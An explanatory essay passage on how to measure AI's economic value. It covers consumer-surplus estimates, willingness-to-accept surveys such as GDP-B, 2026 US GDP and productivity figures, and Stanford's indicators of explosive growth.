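Consumer surplus captures the value that low prices leave out. Epoch AI's debugging comparison allows a rough estimate. An hour of debugging cost $50 to $100 from an engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5, so the customer saved between 4 and 99 times what the AI cost. If all of the $100 billion in revenue had paid for work with similar savings, customers would have gained between $400 billion and $9.9 trillion a year.

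The top of that range can't be right, because it is about as much as all American workers earn. Many customers would never have hired an engineer for $100, so their gain is smaller than the price difference. The lower figure isn't reliable either, because much AI use replaces something no more expensive than a web search.

A better method is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. Trammell describes a project called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) that regularly runs such surveys. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an AI assistant and would want $100 to go without it for a month. Their surplus is $80 a month. Ten million such users would gain $9.6 billion a year from a product with $2.4 billion in annual revenue.

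The wording of the question matters a great deal, as it did when we asked what would be lost without the AI. If the same users could switch to a rival assistant, they might want only $25 to give up this one, and the surplus would drop to $600 million. Consumer surveys also leave out AI's value to businesses, which may keep the gain as profit or pass it on through lower prices. Even for one product, a careful estimate takes a lot of work. A commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* mentions an influential 2002 paper entirely about the benefits of the minivan, and thinks repeating that exercise every year for the whole economy is hopeless.

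Trammell thinks a perfect survey would solve the usual problem of valuing new goods, including free ones. It wouldn't solve the problem with the string quartets, because GDP would still depend on the order in which the goods appeared.

### The latest American figures

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. This is fast for a rich country, but far below 10%. The upward revision came partly from business investment in the AI build-out and partly from consumer spending.

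GDP includes investment in AI as well as output from AI. Spending on a data center counts during construction, before any AI runs there, and would count even if the building then stood empty. The growth figure therefore partly reflects how much companies expect AI to earn. Spending on imported chips doesn't add to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports.

Productivity should be a better sign of what AI is already doing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for such growth over the past two years. There is no sign yet of the rough doubling in productivity growth that Anthropic estimated AI would bring, but Anthropic assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI over ten years, so the 2.1% doesn't refute its estimate.

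AI could also be adding too little to detect in GDP. Even if the whole $100 billion in revenue were new American value added in a single year, it would be about 0.3% of a GDP of roughly $30 trillion, which is smaller than the ordinary ups and downs in productivity.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 12 statistics that should change if AI causes explosive growth. As of May 2026, seven gave no evidence of this, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab didn't consider the results decisive overall. Growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra work and equipment don't explain, was in line with recent years. Computing equipment's share of all business equipment had risen, but only back to its level of the early 2000s.

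One of the two strong signals is the share of income that goes to capital instead of workers, which should approach 100% if machines replace people completely. This share has been rising, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the rise as a long-running trend, so much of it probably has nothing to do with recent AI. Capital income also includes the profits of oil companies and the rent on office buildings, so the capital share could be the same whether AI earned 1% or 5% of national income.
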